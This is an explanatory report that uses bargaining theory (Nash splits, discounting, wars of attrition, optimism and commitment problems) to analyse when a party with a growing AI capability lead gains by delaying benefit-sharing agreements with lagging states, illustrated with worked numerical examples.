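# Strategic delay of AI benefit-sharing agreements while a capability lead grows

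## What is an AI benefit-sharing agreement, and what does each side have without one?

An AI benefit-sharing agreement is a deal in which a party with advanced AI gives others part of the gains, as computing power, use of its models or money. The party with advanced AI often asks for something in return, such as a promise not to build rival systems. A side that expects to be in a stronger position next year may delay strategically, putting off a deal that would leave everyone better off today because it hopes for better terms later. Economists have long studied such delay in wage talks, and political scientists have studied it in the run-up to wars.

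The simplest case has two parties. The *leader* has the stronger AI capability, and its lead is usually growing. The *lagging party* bargains with the leader over a share of AI's benefits.

### What there is to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), groups the options by the stage of AI production the benefit comes from. A leader can share the resources used to build AI, access to the finished systems, or the profits.

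Resources include compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods. Several states could, for example, pay for shared compute and let developers from poorer countries use it, much as states pooled resources at CERN to do particle physics.

When the leader shares access, it continues to develop the AI systems itself but makes them available to more users. Governments can help foreign buyers pay for access. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised only about $8 million for purchases of American AI. Companies can also charge less in poorer countries, but in January 2025 OpenAI charged $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus worldwide. At that price, a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries.

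AI companies could share their profits, though their shareholders would probably be hard to persuade. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, AI companies would promise to donate a meaningful part of their profits once these passed a very high threshold, perhaps a noticeable fraction of world output. Alternatively, governments and companies could pay into a global fund that makes grants abroad.

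These options differ in how much power they transfer to the recipient. Cash is the most flexible for the recipient. Compute and training know-how help the recipient build its own systems, so the leader gives up some of its advantage, but the leader can switch off cloud access. Dennis and colleagues warn that shared technology may narrow the gap enough to draw the lagging party into a race it would otherwise have avoided. They also warn that a recipient that has planned around a benefit may end up more vulnerable than before if the leader withdraws it.

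### What the leader wants back, and from whom

A donor may share the benefits of AI without requiring anything in return. For example, it may want to speed up growth in poor countries or support their technological self-determination, meaning their ability to develop and regulate AI on their own terms. A donor with only these motives has little to bargain over. Dennis and colleagues also describe geopolitical motives, for which the leader shares benefits in exchange for something from the recipient.

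A benefit-sharing agreement can encourage restraint, because a state that expects a share of the gains loses less by coming second and so has less reason to take risks to come first. The leader can also make access conditional on safety rules. The precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit the dangers. A leader that is far ahead might want other states to accept its lead. Dennis and colleagues imagine a dominant United States offering competitor states limited benefits to reassure them that their fundamental economic and security interests are safe. The leader could also seek more ordinary returns, such as help enforcing export controls on chips or a bigger share of a growing market.

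Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, are more critical of such trades. They compare benefit sharing to foreign aid, which countries also use to compete for soft power, and expect that on its present course it will further concentrate power in the United States and China. If they are right, some recipients will give up future independence for their share, and any estimate of what a deal is worth to them should include that loss.

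The parties to an agreement can include companies and coalitions of states as well as individual governments. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues used "frontier AI states" for the homes of the most advanced developers, chiefly the United States and China, and described companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as trying to catch up. The lagging party could be a close rival or a country with no frontier developer. Companies own the models and earn the profits, so a government may be unable to deliver some forms of sharing without them. States can also form coalitions, either to offer access only to members or to ask for better terms together. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could champion such demands, describing it as the largest open market for the big technology firms and OpenAI's second-largest market. India might therefore have bargaining power without a frontier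 model.

### The fallback and the split

How much a party can ask for depends on what it would have without a deal. Bargaining theorists call this the disagreement payoff, but this report uses the shorter term *fallback*.

The lagging party's fallback is mostly the AI it can get without an agreement. Dennis and colleagues note that by early 2025 most of the world could download free models near the frontier. Moderate use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading paid model, cost about $18 a month, or roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, though prices were falling fast. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet access, which limits this fallback however cheap the models become.

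Without an agreement, the leader keeps its own profits and influence, minus whatever it loses from its rivals' actions when nobody has promised restraint. The economists Esteban and Sakovics point out that the disagreement payoff in bargaining theory represents the outcome of some presumably wasteful interaction after talks fail. In AI, that interaction could be a race or a round of trade restrictions.

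Now put numbers on it. Suppose a deal would be worth 100 to the two sides together, in whatever unit one likes. Without it the leader gets 40 and the lagging party gets 20. The *surplus* is what the deal adds:

100 − (40 + 20) = 40

In an *equal-surplus split*, each side receives its fallback plus half the surplus. The leader gets 40 + 20 = 60 and the lagging party gets 20 + 20 = 40.

The economist Rasmusen gives an intuition for why the two sides would split the gains from agreement equally. Whoever has the bigger share of the gains loses more if talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough. John Nash's 1950 formula gives the same answer by picking the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. At 60 to 40, each side gains 20 and the product is 400, while at 50 to 50 the gains are 10 and 30 and the product is 300.

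An even split is still a benchmark. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, expects the two sides to divide the surplus equally when they are equally patient and equally averse to risk. He adds that poor countries tend to be in more of a hurry than rich ones and get worse terms as a result. A lagging party that badly needs the money might have to settle for less than 40.

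Write *L* for the leader's fallback and *G* for the lagging party's. With a deal worth 100, the leader's share is

*L* + (100 − *L* − *G*)/2 = 50 + (*L* − *G*)/2

so the split depends only on the gap between the two fallbacks. Some variations on the example:

| Case | Leader's fallback | Lagging party's fallback | Surplus | Split (leader–lagging) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running example | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60–40 |
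| Leader's fallback 10 higher | 50 | 20 | 30 | 65–35 |
| Lagging party's fallback 10 higher | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55–45 |
| Both 10 higher | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60–40 |

Both sides sign in all of these cases, so neither uses its fallback. The leader still collects 5 more in the second row than in the first, even though the deal has become less useful and the surplus has dropped from 40 to 30. Both sides know that the leader could do better alone than before, so the lagging party has to offer it more to make signing worthwhile.

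Real bargainers seem to respond to fallbacks less than this logic implies. In a laboratory experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, gave subjects randomly drawn fallbacks that both sides could see. The subjects responded to changes in the fallbacks about half as much as theory predicts. At that rate, 10 more points of fallback would bring the leader 2 or 3 more points of the deal instead of 5. Governments with expert staff may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but the calculations above are probably upper estimates.

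A fallback's effect on the deal also depends on when a party can use it. Muthoo separates an *outside option*, which a party gets only by leaving the talks for good, from an *inside option*, which it enjoys while the talks go on. In his example of a house sale, another buyer's offer is the seller's outside option, and the pleasure of living in the house until it sells is her inside option. An outside option helps a party only if it is worth more than what the party would get anyway, because otherwise the threat to leave isn't credible. If the 40 and the 20 are pure outside options, two equally patient sides would split the 100 evenly. An outside option of 49 would leave the leader's share at 50, while one of 55 would raise it to 55.

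The equal-surplus split therefore needs a justification, which Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) supply in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*. They modelled two sides who take turns making offers and want to settle either because time is valuable or because the talks might collapse. In both versions, the result approaches Nash's formula as the pressure to settle becomes very small, provided the disagreement point matches the motive for settling. The right point is what each side receives while they disagree if the motive is impatience, or what each side has after the talks collapse if the motive is fear of collapse.

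AI seems to fit the first description fairly well. The leader can profit from its lead during the talks by selling services and training models, while the lagging party goes on using whatever AI it can buy or download. An exclusive pact with a third country would end the talks, so it is closer to an outside option and should affect the terms only if it is good enough.

### Reasons for delay

The same payoff is worth less the later it arrives. The *discount factor*, δ, is the value today of one unit received next period, and it lies between 0 and 1. If a period is a year and δ is 0.9, the leader's 60 next year is worth 54 now. A party gains by waiting only if its terms improve enough to make up for that loss.

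*Stalling* means putting off an agreement for the sake of those better terms. Plenty of delay has other causes.

Sometimes the sides do not know enough to agree. In Muthoo's account of strikes, a firm knows its revenue and the union does not, so a prosperous firm has reason to claim it is poor. A firm that really is poor can prove it by holding out. An AI leader similarly knows more than anyone else about its unreleased models, and a lagging party may wait to see whether they are as good as the leader claims. Overconfidence can also prevent agreement. In the experiment behind *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, bargaining broke down more than three times as often when the subjects had done an easy task as when they had done a hard one. A large surplus seems to have helped, since every pair reached agreement when the easy task came with a high surplus.

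Domestic politics can also delay a deal. Before international talks, governments sometimes stir up public opinion so that they can credibly refuse concessions. Muthoo observes that this strengthens a government's bargaining position, but two governments that have made incompatible promises to their voters may be unable to reach a deal. Voters may also dislike the idea of sharing. Dennis and colleagues point out that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid, 0.7% of national income.

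Some delay occurs in good faith because the terms take time to work out. Negotiators have to decide whether to divide the benefits equally among states or among people, and which institution should distribute the money in a country with a weak government. They may also have to arrange several kinds of help at once, since compute is of little use without people who can run it.

One way to distinguish stalling from other causes of delay is to ask what would end it. A stalling party should sign at once if it learns that the terms will never improve. That news would not end the delay if a government lacks the votes to ratify or officials have not finished the allocation rules. Outsiders have trouble telling the difference because a stalling party can always blame its parliament or the paperwork.

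The side that gains by stalling may not be the current leader, because the gain depends on how each side's fallback is changing. The *rising side* is the party whose fallback is improving, and the *declining side* is the party whose fallback is getting worse. If both fallbacks are growing, the split shifts toward the side whose fallback grows faster. If they grow equally, the split stays the same, so neither side gets better terms by waiting.

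So a lagging party that is catching up may be the one that delays. Suppose it expects its fallback to rise from 20 to 30 within a year, perhaps because free models are improving, while the leader's stays at 40. Its share of an agreement would then rise from 40 to 45. With δ at 0.9, that is worth 40.5 today, slightly more than the 40 it could have now, ignoring anything the two sides earn in the meantime. The leader, though still ahead, would be better off signing immediately. If each side believes the gap is changing in its favor, at least one is mistaken, but both may wait.

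## When does the leader gain by waiting?

In the earlier example, a deal was worth 100, the fallbacks were 40 for the leader and 20 for the lagging party, and the split was 60–40. Now suppose both sides know that the leader is pulling ahead. In a year, the leader will be able to get 60 without a deal and the lagging party only 10, perhaps because the leader's newer systems will have taken over some of the lagging party's export markets.

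The deal will add less next year, because the surplus shrinks to 100 − (60 + 10) = 30, but the leader's share still grows. The leader gets 60 + 15 = 75, and the lagging party gets 10 + 15 = 25.

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, receiving 75 next year is worth 67.5 to the leader today. That is more than the 60 it would get by signing now, so the leader gains by waiting. The break-even δ is 60/75 = 0.8, and a leader with a lower δ does better by signing now.

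### How fast the lead has to grow

Write *s*₀ for the leader's share of a deal today and *s*₁ for its share next year. The leader gains by waiting if

δ*s*₁ > *s*₀

In terms of the gap between the two fallbacks, the same condition is

δ > (100 + *g*₀)/(100 + *g*₁)

where *g*₀ is the gap today and *g*₁ the gap next year. In the example, the gap grows from 20 to 50 and the right-hand side is 120/150, or 0.8. If δ is 0.9, the gap has to grow from 20 to more than 33 before waiting pays. Here are some other possibilities:

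| Next year's fallbacks (leader, lagging party) | Next year's split | Break-even δ | Leader's share, valued today at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 10 | 75–25 | 0.80 | 67.5 |
| 60, 20 | 70–30 | 0.86 | 63 |
| 50, 20 | 65–35 | 0.92 | 58.5 |
| 50, 30 | 60–40 | 1.00 | 54 |

In the last two rows, the leader does better by signing today. When its fallback rises from 40 to 50 and the lagging party's does not change, the extra 5 points it would get from the deal do not make up for a year's delay.

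The leader can gain by waiting even if it is not certain that its lead will grow. If the fallbacks may either move to 60 and 10 or stay where they are, the leader gains by waiting when the chance of the move is above 44%. But if the split moved only about half as far as theory predicts, as in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment, the leader's share next year would be 67.5 instead of 75. That is worth 60.75 today, so the leader would gain almost nothing by waiting.

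### Deals that pay out every year

So far we have assumed that the deal pays out once. Many benefit-sharing agreements would pay out every year, for example if the leader supplies computing power or access to its models. Leventoğlu and Tarar, in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, study international crises with payoffs of this kind. Each side receives its status quo payoff until they agree, and its agreed share in every period afterwards.

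Suppose the deal yields 100 a year indefinitely. The fallbacks are yearly amounts too, 40 and 20 this year and 60 and 10 from next year on. If the leader signs a permanent 60–40 deal today, it gets 60 every year. If it waits, it gets its fallback of 40 this year and 75 every year after that. Waiting therefore costs it 20 once and earns it an extra 15 a year from then on. The condition for waiting becomes

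(1 − δ)*L*₀ + δ*s*₁ > *s*₀

where *L*₀ is the leader's fallback this year. The break-even δ falls from 0.8 to about 0.57, so even a fairly impatient leader would wait.

This depends on how long the gains last. If the arrangement were certain to end after two years, the leader would give up 20 this year by waiting and gain 15 next year, so it should sign now. If the arrangement were certain to end after three years, the leader would gain slightly by waiting at a δ of 0.9.

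### Why not sign today on better terms?

A serious objection is that the calculation lets next year's fallbacks affect next year's deal but not today's. A lagging party that sees the shift coming has no reason to insist on 40, because if the talks take a year it will get 25, which is worth 22.5 now.

So the leader needs at least 67.5 today and the lagging party at least 22.5. That adds up to 90, and a deal today is worth 100, so the two sides have 10 left to share. A binding deal that gives the leader 72.5 and the lagging party 27.5 makes each of them 5 better off than waiting. The deal has to be binding because otherwise the leader could reopen the talks next year and get 75.

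This result holds whatever the fallbacks are next year. The two shares will still add up to 100, which is worth 90 today. As long as the two sides expect the same future and can divide the deal as they like, waiting only loses 10. A foreseen shift in power should therefore change the terms of the deal but not its date. The lagging party gets 12.5 points less than under the 60–40 split, and it takes that loss before the leader's position has improved.

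The same is true of a deal that pays out every year. At a δ of 0.9, an endless stream of 100 a year is worth 1,000 today. Waiting a year is worth 715 to the leader and 245 to the lagging party, or 960 in total. Both would do better with a permanent split of 73.5 to 26.5, or with a schedule that gives the leader 60 this year and 75 every year after that.

Economists have studied bargaining under changing conditions. *Dynamic Bargaining Theory* (Coles, 1994) contrasts a "myopic" Nash split with the outcome of bargaining between parties who look ahead. It focuses on equilibria in which the parties trade as soon as they start negotiating, on terms that depend on when they start. In *Bargaining in a non-stationary environment* (Coles and Muthoo, 2003), two players take turns making offers while the set of possible payoffs changes smoothly. There can be many equilibria, but only one survives as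 the time between offers becomes very short. The paper extends this result to cases where the players' inside options, meaning what they get while talks continue, change over time. An AI leader is in roughly that position if it earns more from its lead with every month of talks.

The 72.5 also has a natural interpretation in these models. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2016) defines a party's bargaining power as its share of what the two sides gain by agreeing now instead of negotiating for one more period. In the example that gain is 10, so equally strong bargainers each get 5 on top of what waiting is worth to them.

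If the lead will keep growing after next year, today's terms should reflect that too. Suppose the fallbacks move to 75 and 5 in the second year, when the split would be 85–15. Working backwards, a deal next year should give the leader 0.9 × 85 + 5 = 81.5, and a deal today should give it 0.9 × 81.5 + 5, or about 78. The lagging party gets about 22, barely more than its current fallback of 20, and should still sign.

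Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, notes that agreement is typically immediate in models where both sides know everything relevant and can make any offer they like, however patient they are. A growing lead is therefore not enough by itself to explain stalling. An explanation also has to identify how the real talks differ from this benchmark.

### When the terms cannot adjust

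The lagging party may be unable to deliver the 72.5–27.5 deal. Its parliament might refuse to ratify anything that leaves the country less than 35, or what the country can offer, such as market access or a promise of restraint, might have limited value to the leader. Suppose that for one of these reasons the leader can get at most 65 today. Waiting is worth 67.5 to the leader, so it turns down 65, and the lagging party ends up with 25 next year. If the parliament's demand for 35 was the reason, that demand left the country worse off.

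But a cap only has this effect if the leader expects it to loosen. If the leader can get no more than 65 next year either, waiting is worth 58.5 and it should take the 65 now. The leader has to expect more than 72 next year to turn down 65 today. The cap might rise that far if the widening gap frightens the lagging party's voters into accepting terms they now reject, or if a new government takes office. This seems less likely if the cap comes from what the lagging party physically has to offer.

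Negotiators can also have only a few packages to choose from. A government that has spent months getting its ministries to back one text may find it very hard to produce another. Fearon takes the extreme case, in which only two deals are possible. Both states prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. They play what game theorists call a war of attrition, in which each holds out for its favourite and bears the losses from having no agreement until one gives in.

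Neither state knows exactly when the other will concede. The longer it holds out, the better its chances of winning, but the more it loses if the other side is stubborn. In equilibrium these considerations balance at every moment. If the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is

stake / (*r* × combined gain)

The stake is the yearly difference between the two deals, and *r* is the yearly discount rate. The combined gain is the sum of what each state would gain over its fallback by accepting the deal it likes less.

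Suppose the only two packages are 60–40 and 75–25, paid every year, and the fallbacks stay at 40 and 20. The stake is 15. The leader would gain 20 by accepting 60, and the lagging party would gain 5 by accepting 25, so the combined gain is 25. With *r* at 10%, roughly the same as a δ of 0.9, the expected delay is 15/(0.1 × 25) = 6 years. Delays are shorter in Fearon's illustration, where the states settle within a year about 63% of the time, because they lose much more relative to the stake by going without a deal. These figures are for the slowest equilibrium, and in others one side may well concede on the first day.

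A lower discount rate makes the delay longer. At 5%, it grows from six years to twelve. A state that cares about the distant future values the better deal more and loses little by conceding later. This goes against a well-known argument in international relations that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheat has more to lose. Fearon accepts that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce, but argues that it also gives states more reason to fight over the terms.

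States have little to win by holding out over a one-off currency intervention, because the gains soon disappear. The rules of a trade regime may bind for decades, so better terms can be worth waiting for. A deal that sets each country's share of AI profits for a generation would resemble the trade regime, while a deal over one year's computing power would be closer to the currency intervention. If Fearon is right, the generation-long deal should take much longer to reach, even if the leader's advantage is not growing.

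Some evidence suggests that disputes over terms do hold up agreements between states. Fearon cites Putnam and Bayne's study of the 1978 Bonn summit, which found little sign that fear of cheating held up the talks, and several studies of negotiations over arms, trade and finance in which the states could not agree who should back down. He warns that this evidence is biased, because states that expect the other side to cheat have no reason to bargain seriously, so they sign something vague or do not negotiate. Researchers who look only at serious negotiations will miss the cases in which fear of cheating was the obstacle.

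### What the other side does not know

The states in this war of attrition know how much the lack of an agreement costs each other. Fearon also considers states that know only their own costs. He sets the stake at 1 a year and lets each state's yearly cost of having no deal lie anywhere between 1 and 2, with all values equally likely. A state with cost *c* then holds out for

*t*(*c*) = (1/*r*) ln[*c* / 2(*c* − 1)]

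years. With *r* at 10%, a state with a cost of 2 gives in immediately. One with a cost of 1.5 holds out for about 4 years, and one with a cost of 1.1 is prepared to hold out for about 17. The talks end when the state with the higher cost gives up.

A party with a good fallback loses less while there is no agreement, so it can hold out longer. A leader with strong unreleased models can therefore prove its strength by waiting, much as the poor firm in Muthoo's account of strikes proves that it is poor. Waiting can also get the leader better terms because its fallback is improving, which is a separate effect from revealing its strength. The two could easily occur together, since a fast-growing lead also makes the lagging party's information go out of date sooner.

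Fearon says that theory gives no clear answer on whether this would still happen if the sides could propose any division they liked. Under some conditions, agreement comes almost at once as the losses from delay approach zero, which is the opposite of what happens in the war of attrition. This result, known as the Coase conjecture, requires that one side makes all the offers, that only the other side has a secret, and that both know there are gains to be had. AI negotiations probably don't meet the first two conditions, because a lagging government can make counteroffers and the leader has secrets of its own. In other models, tough bargainers hold out even when they can divide the gains in any number of ways. They must wait longer to show that they are tough when they lose little by waiting.

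Speeding up the talks may not help much. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987) models bargainers who choose how long to wait before making their next offer. In some equilibria, they reply slowly to signal strength, and the delay remains even if the rules allow nearly instant responses.

Private information can also turn a good alternative into a disadvantage. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren looks at a seller who can break off the talks and sell on the open market. A buyer who does not value the good highly would normally show this by replying slowly, but the seller's alternative limits how long the buyer can delay. As a result, buyers who value the good highly no longer always accept the first offer, and the seller is worse off. An AI leader that can quickly sell access to another country might face a similar problem,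 because its partner would have less opportunity to prove that it cannot pay more.

Delay is at least better than war. Leventoğlu and Tarar show that a state that receives a low opening offer may make a counteroffer if it cares enough about the future, whereas many models of international crises predict that it will either accept or go to war. Their examples include the six-nation talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, which began in 2003 and went through several rounds of offers before an agreement in February 2007. An impatient political leader, such as one who expects to lose office soon, is more dangerous in their model because he gains little by waiting for a better offer.

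### When both sides think time favours them

The benchmark also assumes that the two sides expect the same future. Suppose the leader still expects 75 next year, but the lagging party thinks free models will soon close the gap and expects 60 for itself. Their claims are worth 67.5 and 54 today, a total of 121.5, but there is only 100 to divide.

A much smaller disagreement would also have prevented a deal. At a δ of 0.9, no deal is possible today once the expected shares add up to more than 111. If the leader expects 75 and the lagging party expects 37, they cannot agree, even though the lagging party accepts that its position will get worse.

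*Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) uses pretrial negotiations to explain how optimism can prevent a settlement. Suppose the plaintiff gives herself a 70% chance of winning and the defendant puts it at 40%. They will go to court if their combined legal costs are less than 30% of the award. Such optimism is common, even among experienced negotiators.

This explanation assumes that the dispute will end next year, as a court ruling ends a lawsuit, but two governments that disagree this year can still disagree next year. Yildiz's *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* shows that if both sides will remain optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately.

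For example, suppose the two sides lose the deal if they have not signed by a certain date, and each year of delay reduces its value to them by 10%. On the last day, whichever side is stronger can dictate the terms, and each side thinks it has a 75% chance of being the stronger one. Three years before the deadline, waiting until the last day is worth 0.75 × 0.9³, or about 55% of the deal, to each side. No split can give both of them 55%, so they wait. Four years before the deadline, waiting is worth only about 49% to each, so they can sign.

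Five years earlier, each side is just as confident that it will be the stronger one next year. But both know that they would reach a deal next year, and that each would then have to leave the other about 49%. Being stronger would only decide who gets the small remainder, which is not worth a year's delay. So they sign immediately, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

Optimism can cause a long delay only if a particular future date is important. Simsek and Yildiz argue that this happens when bargaining power is about to become more durable. Before an election, for example, each party can hope to win. Afterwards, both know who has won and that the result will last for years, so the winner can get terms that reflect its stronger position. They cite Mayhew's finding that between 1947 and 1990 the US Congress passed 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential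 election than in the two years after.

The AI equivalent might be a capability that both sides expect to settle who is ahead for a long time. If each is confident of reaching it first, neither will want to agree on terms beforehand. A lead that both sides can see growing steadily gives them no such date to wait for. Simsek and Yildiz also find that a deadline causes less delay when nobody is sure when it will fall. The arrival of a decisive capability would be hard to predict, so it might delay an agreement less than an election does.

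Optimists may also wait because they expect the evidence to prove them right. In another of his models, Yildiz lets the two sides learn about their bargaining positions while they negotiate. Each expects the other to see the facts soon and become more reasonable. They settle once they are learning too slowly to justify waiting, by which time they may have lost about 17% of what there was to share. If they wait for a deadline, they can lose about half.

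*Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) finds that litigants settle as soon as public information about their case arrives. Public tests of new AI models could likewise lead governments that disagree about who is ahead to reach an agreement. Unlike the evidence in a court case, though, new models keep coming, so a government disappointed by one release can hope for better results from the next.

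When a party with private information holds out, its opponent learns that the party is probably strong, and the opponent may concede sooner. Optimistic parties know from the beginning that they disagree, so a refusal doesn't reveal the same kind of information. In Yildiz's deadline model, both sides can predict on the first day that they will not sign until the last, and each thinks the other is mistaken.

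### When waiting is worth more than signing

All these delays leave the two sides with less to share, so they would have done better, at least on average, by settling on the same terms earlier. But in some cases they should wait even if they trust each other completely and agree about everything.

The simplest case is a deal that is growing in value. If a deal is worth 100 today and will be worth 120 next year, waiting is worth 0.9 × 120 = 108 at a discount factor of 0.9. Any division of 100 today leaves at least one side worse off than it would be by waiting. *A Stochastic Model of Sequential Bargaining with Complete Information* (Merlo and Wilson, 1995) studies a more general case, in which any number of parties bargain over a total that changes at random and everyone has to consent to a deal. *Efficient delays in a stochastic model of bargaining* (Merlo and Wilson, 1997) shows that when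 the parties are equally patient and can divide the total however they like, they reach an efficient outcome, which sometimes involves delay.

In *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining* (Ortner, 2012), parties with the same beliefs sign exactly when a single owner of the whole surplus would choose to cash it in. Their rivalry over the shares does not affect the timing.

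At a δ of 0.9, the value of a deal must grow by more than 11% a year to make up for the delay. AI could plausibly produce that much growth, but two governments can share in it without waiting if they agree today on percentages of AI's future profits. Waiting makes sense only if signing now would lock in something that will soon be out of date, such as access to a particular model or a data centre built around this year's chips.

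Waiting can also be efficient when the leader's fallback is risky. In the running example, the leader's fallback is certain to rise to 60. Suppose instead that the leader is betting on a breakthrough. Next year its fallback will be 120 if the bet succeeds and 0 if it fails, with equal chances, so the average is still 60. The lagging party's fallback will be 10 either way, and a deal will still be worth 100.

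If the bet succeeds, the two fallbacks add up to 130. That is more than a deal is worth, so the sides go their separate ways. If the bet fails, they sign and share 100. The average is 115, which is worth 103.5 today:

0.9 × (½ × 130 + ½ × 100) = 103.5

The leader's share of this is 74.25 and the lagging party's is 29.25, for a total of 103.5. A deal today is worth 100, so it cannot give both parties these amounts. Unlike in the earlier example, no surplus is left to compensate the leader for signing early.

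Waiting makes sense only if the possible gain is large. If a breakthrough would bring the leader 110 instead of 120, waiting is worth 99 and the two sides should sign today. The argument also depends on what the deal prohibits. Signing today loses value because it commits the leader to an arrangement worth 100 even if it could have had 120 alone, perhaps by barring it from building the system in question. If the deal lifted that ban after a breakthrough, the sides could sign it now and lose nothing. "Efficient" here refers only to the two parties to the deal. Other countries may be much worse off if the leader spends the year pursuing a dangerous breakthrough without any agreement on restraint.

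A leader that stalls for its own benefit can claim that waiting is better for everyone. The claim is sometimes true, but optimism can make it look true when it isn't. In one of Ortner's examples, the surplus is small now and may become large. Suppose it has a 50% chance each year of rising to 100 and then stays there. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, a single owner would take the surplus today if it is already above 82. Two bargainers who each expect to have the upper hand in every round would settle today only if it is above 86. If it is between 82 and 86, their optimism makes them wait when settling today would be better.

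That range shrinks as the sides exchange offers more often, and disappears if they can exchange them continuously, because a momentary bargaining advantage is then worth almost nothing. Officials who talk every week should therefore waste little time this way, though governments that need a summit for every new proposal could waste more.

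## Why can the leader not simply promise to share later?

The 72.5–27.5 deal in the running example works only if it binds the leader, and no court can make a powerful state keep its word. A lagging party that expects the leader to reopen the deal may reject terms it would accept if they were binding.

Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Both sides prefer a deal to no deal, but one side would later gain by breaking or reopening it, and nothing can stop that side from doing so. Most of the theory is about war, which is an extreme way of refusing a deal, but the reasoning also applies to milder refusals.

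### A rising power's promise

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states ever fight when war destroys things that both want. The traditional explanation of preventive war is that a declining state attacks before its rival becomes too strong. Fearon finds this incomplete because it doesn't explain why the rising state can't buy off the declining one. The rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it should be willing to make concessions, over many years if necessary.

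His model has two states, A and B, which divide something worth 1 every year. Each year A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. A's chance of winning rises from *p*₁ this year to *p*₂ from next year onward. War reduces B's payoff by *c*, both states have the discount factor δ, and both know all of this.

The solution works backwards from next year:

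1. Next year, A demands as much as it can without making war the better choice for B. That demand is *p*₂ + *c*(1 − δ), and B keeps the rest every year from then on.
2. This year, the most A can give B is the whole 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to B this year, plus the value today of its reduced share in all later years.
3. War this year is worth (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − δ) − *c* to B.

B fights now if war is worth more to it than the best peace A can offer, which happens when

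δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Take a δ of 0.9, so that an endless stream of 1 a year is worth 10 today. If A's chance of winning is 0.5 this year and war costs B 2, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to B. The value of peace depends on how strong A is about to become:

| A's chance of winning next year | A's demand next year | B's yearly share from then on | Best peace for B | War now for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
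| 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 3.16 | 3.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

B accepts peace in the first case and fights in the second. The dividing line is at about 0.58.

When A's chance is about to reach 0.70, B would still keep the peace if it could have everything this year and about 22% a year afterwards. A would keep 78% of every later year, which is worth 7 today, while a war now would bring it less than 5. A therefore has good reason to promise the 22%. But next year war will be worth only 1 to B, so B will settle for 10% a year. A cannot assure B today that it won't take the other 12% then.

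B fights to escape the terms it would have to live with once A was stronger, not because it fears a later attack, since A never attacks in this model. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power.

The problem can arise even without bad intentions. Before the First World War, German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and so threaten Austria-Hungary's stability. Russia might have liked to promise moderation, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth making, because Russia would have been tempted to pursue a bolder policy whatever its wider aims, and Austria would have had to accept it. He doesn't claim that this alone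 caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and their fear of its growth made them more willing to risk war.

B has a commitment problem too. If B could commit to fighting next year over any harsher terms, A would gain no leverage from its new strength, and B could safely make peace today. But B would have no reason to carry out the threat next year, because accepting the harsher terms would leave it no worse off than fighting.

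A lagging government could therefore trust an AI leader's goodwill and still expect worse terms later, if it believes the leader will bargain next year the way governments normally do.

### How large a shift rules out a deal?

In the example, B fights after a fairly small shift, from 0.50 to just over 0.58. One reason is that A makes all the demands, so it can claim the whole surplus from avoiding war next year. Suppose that war would cost A 2 as well. B's decision then depends on who gets that surplus:

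| Who gets next year's surplus | B fights now if A's chance will rise above |
|---|---|
| A gets all of it | 0.58 |
| They split it equally | 0.78 |
| B gets all of it | 0.98 |

The 0.98 illustrates a general result. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, proves that even two sides who know everything relevant cannot reach an efficient outcome under any bargaining procedure if

δ*R*₁ − *R*₀ > *T* − (*R*₀ + *D*₀)

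*T* is the value today of everything the two sides can divide, now and in the future. *R*₀ is what the rising side can guarantee itself from today onward without the other's agreement, for example by fighting, and *R*₁ is what it will be able to guarantee itself from next year onward. *D*₀ is what the declining side can guarantee itself today. The left-hand side is the shift in power over one period, and the right-hand side is the surplus. Bargaining fails when the shift is larger than the surplus.

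The *R*₀ on each side cancels, which leaves a simpler version:

*D*₀ + δ*R*₁ > *T*

The declining side, B, can take *D*₀ now, and the rising side, A, can take *R*₁ next year. If those claims add up to more than the total, no division satisfies both. When A's chance is about to reach 0.70, B's claim is 3 and A's is 4.5 out of a total of 10. A deal could therefore satisfy both, and B fights only because it expects to do badly in next year's talks. When A's chance is about to reach 0.98, the claims add up to slightly more than 10, so changing how the talks are run would not help.

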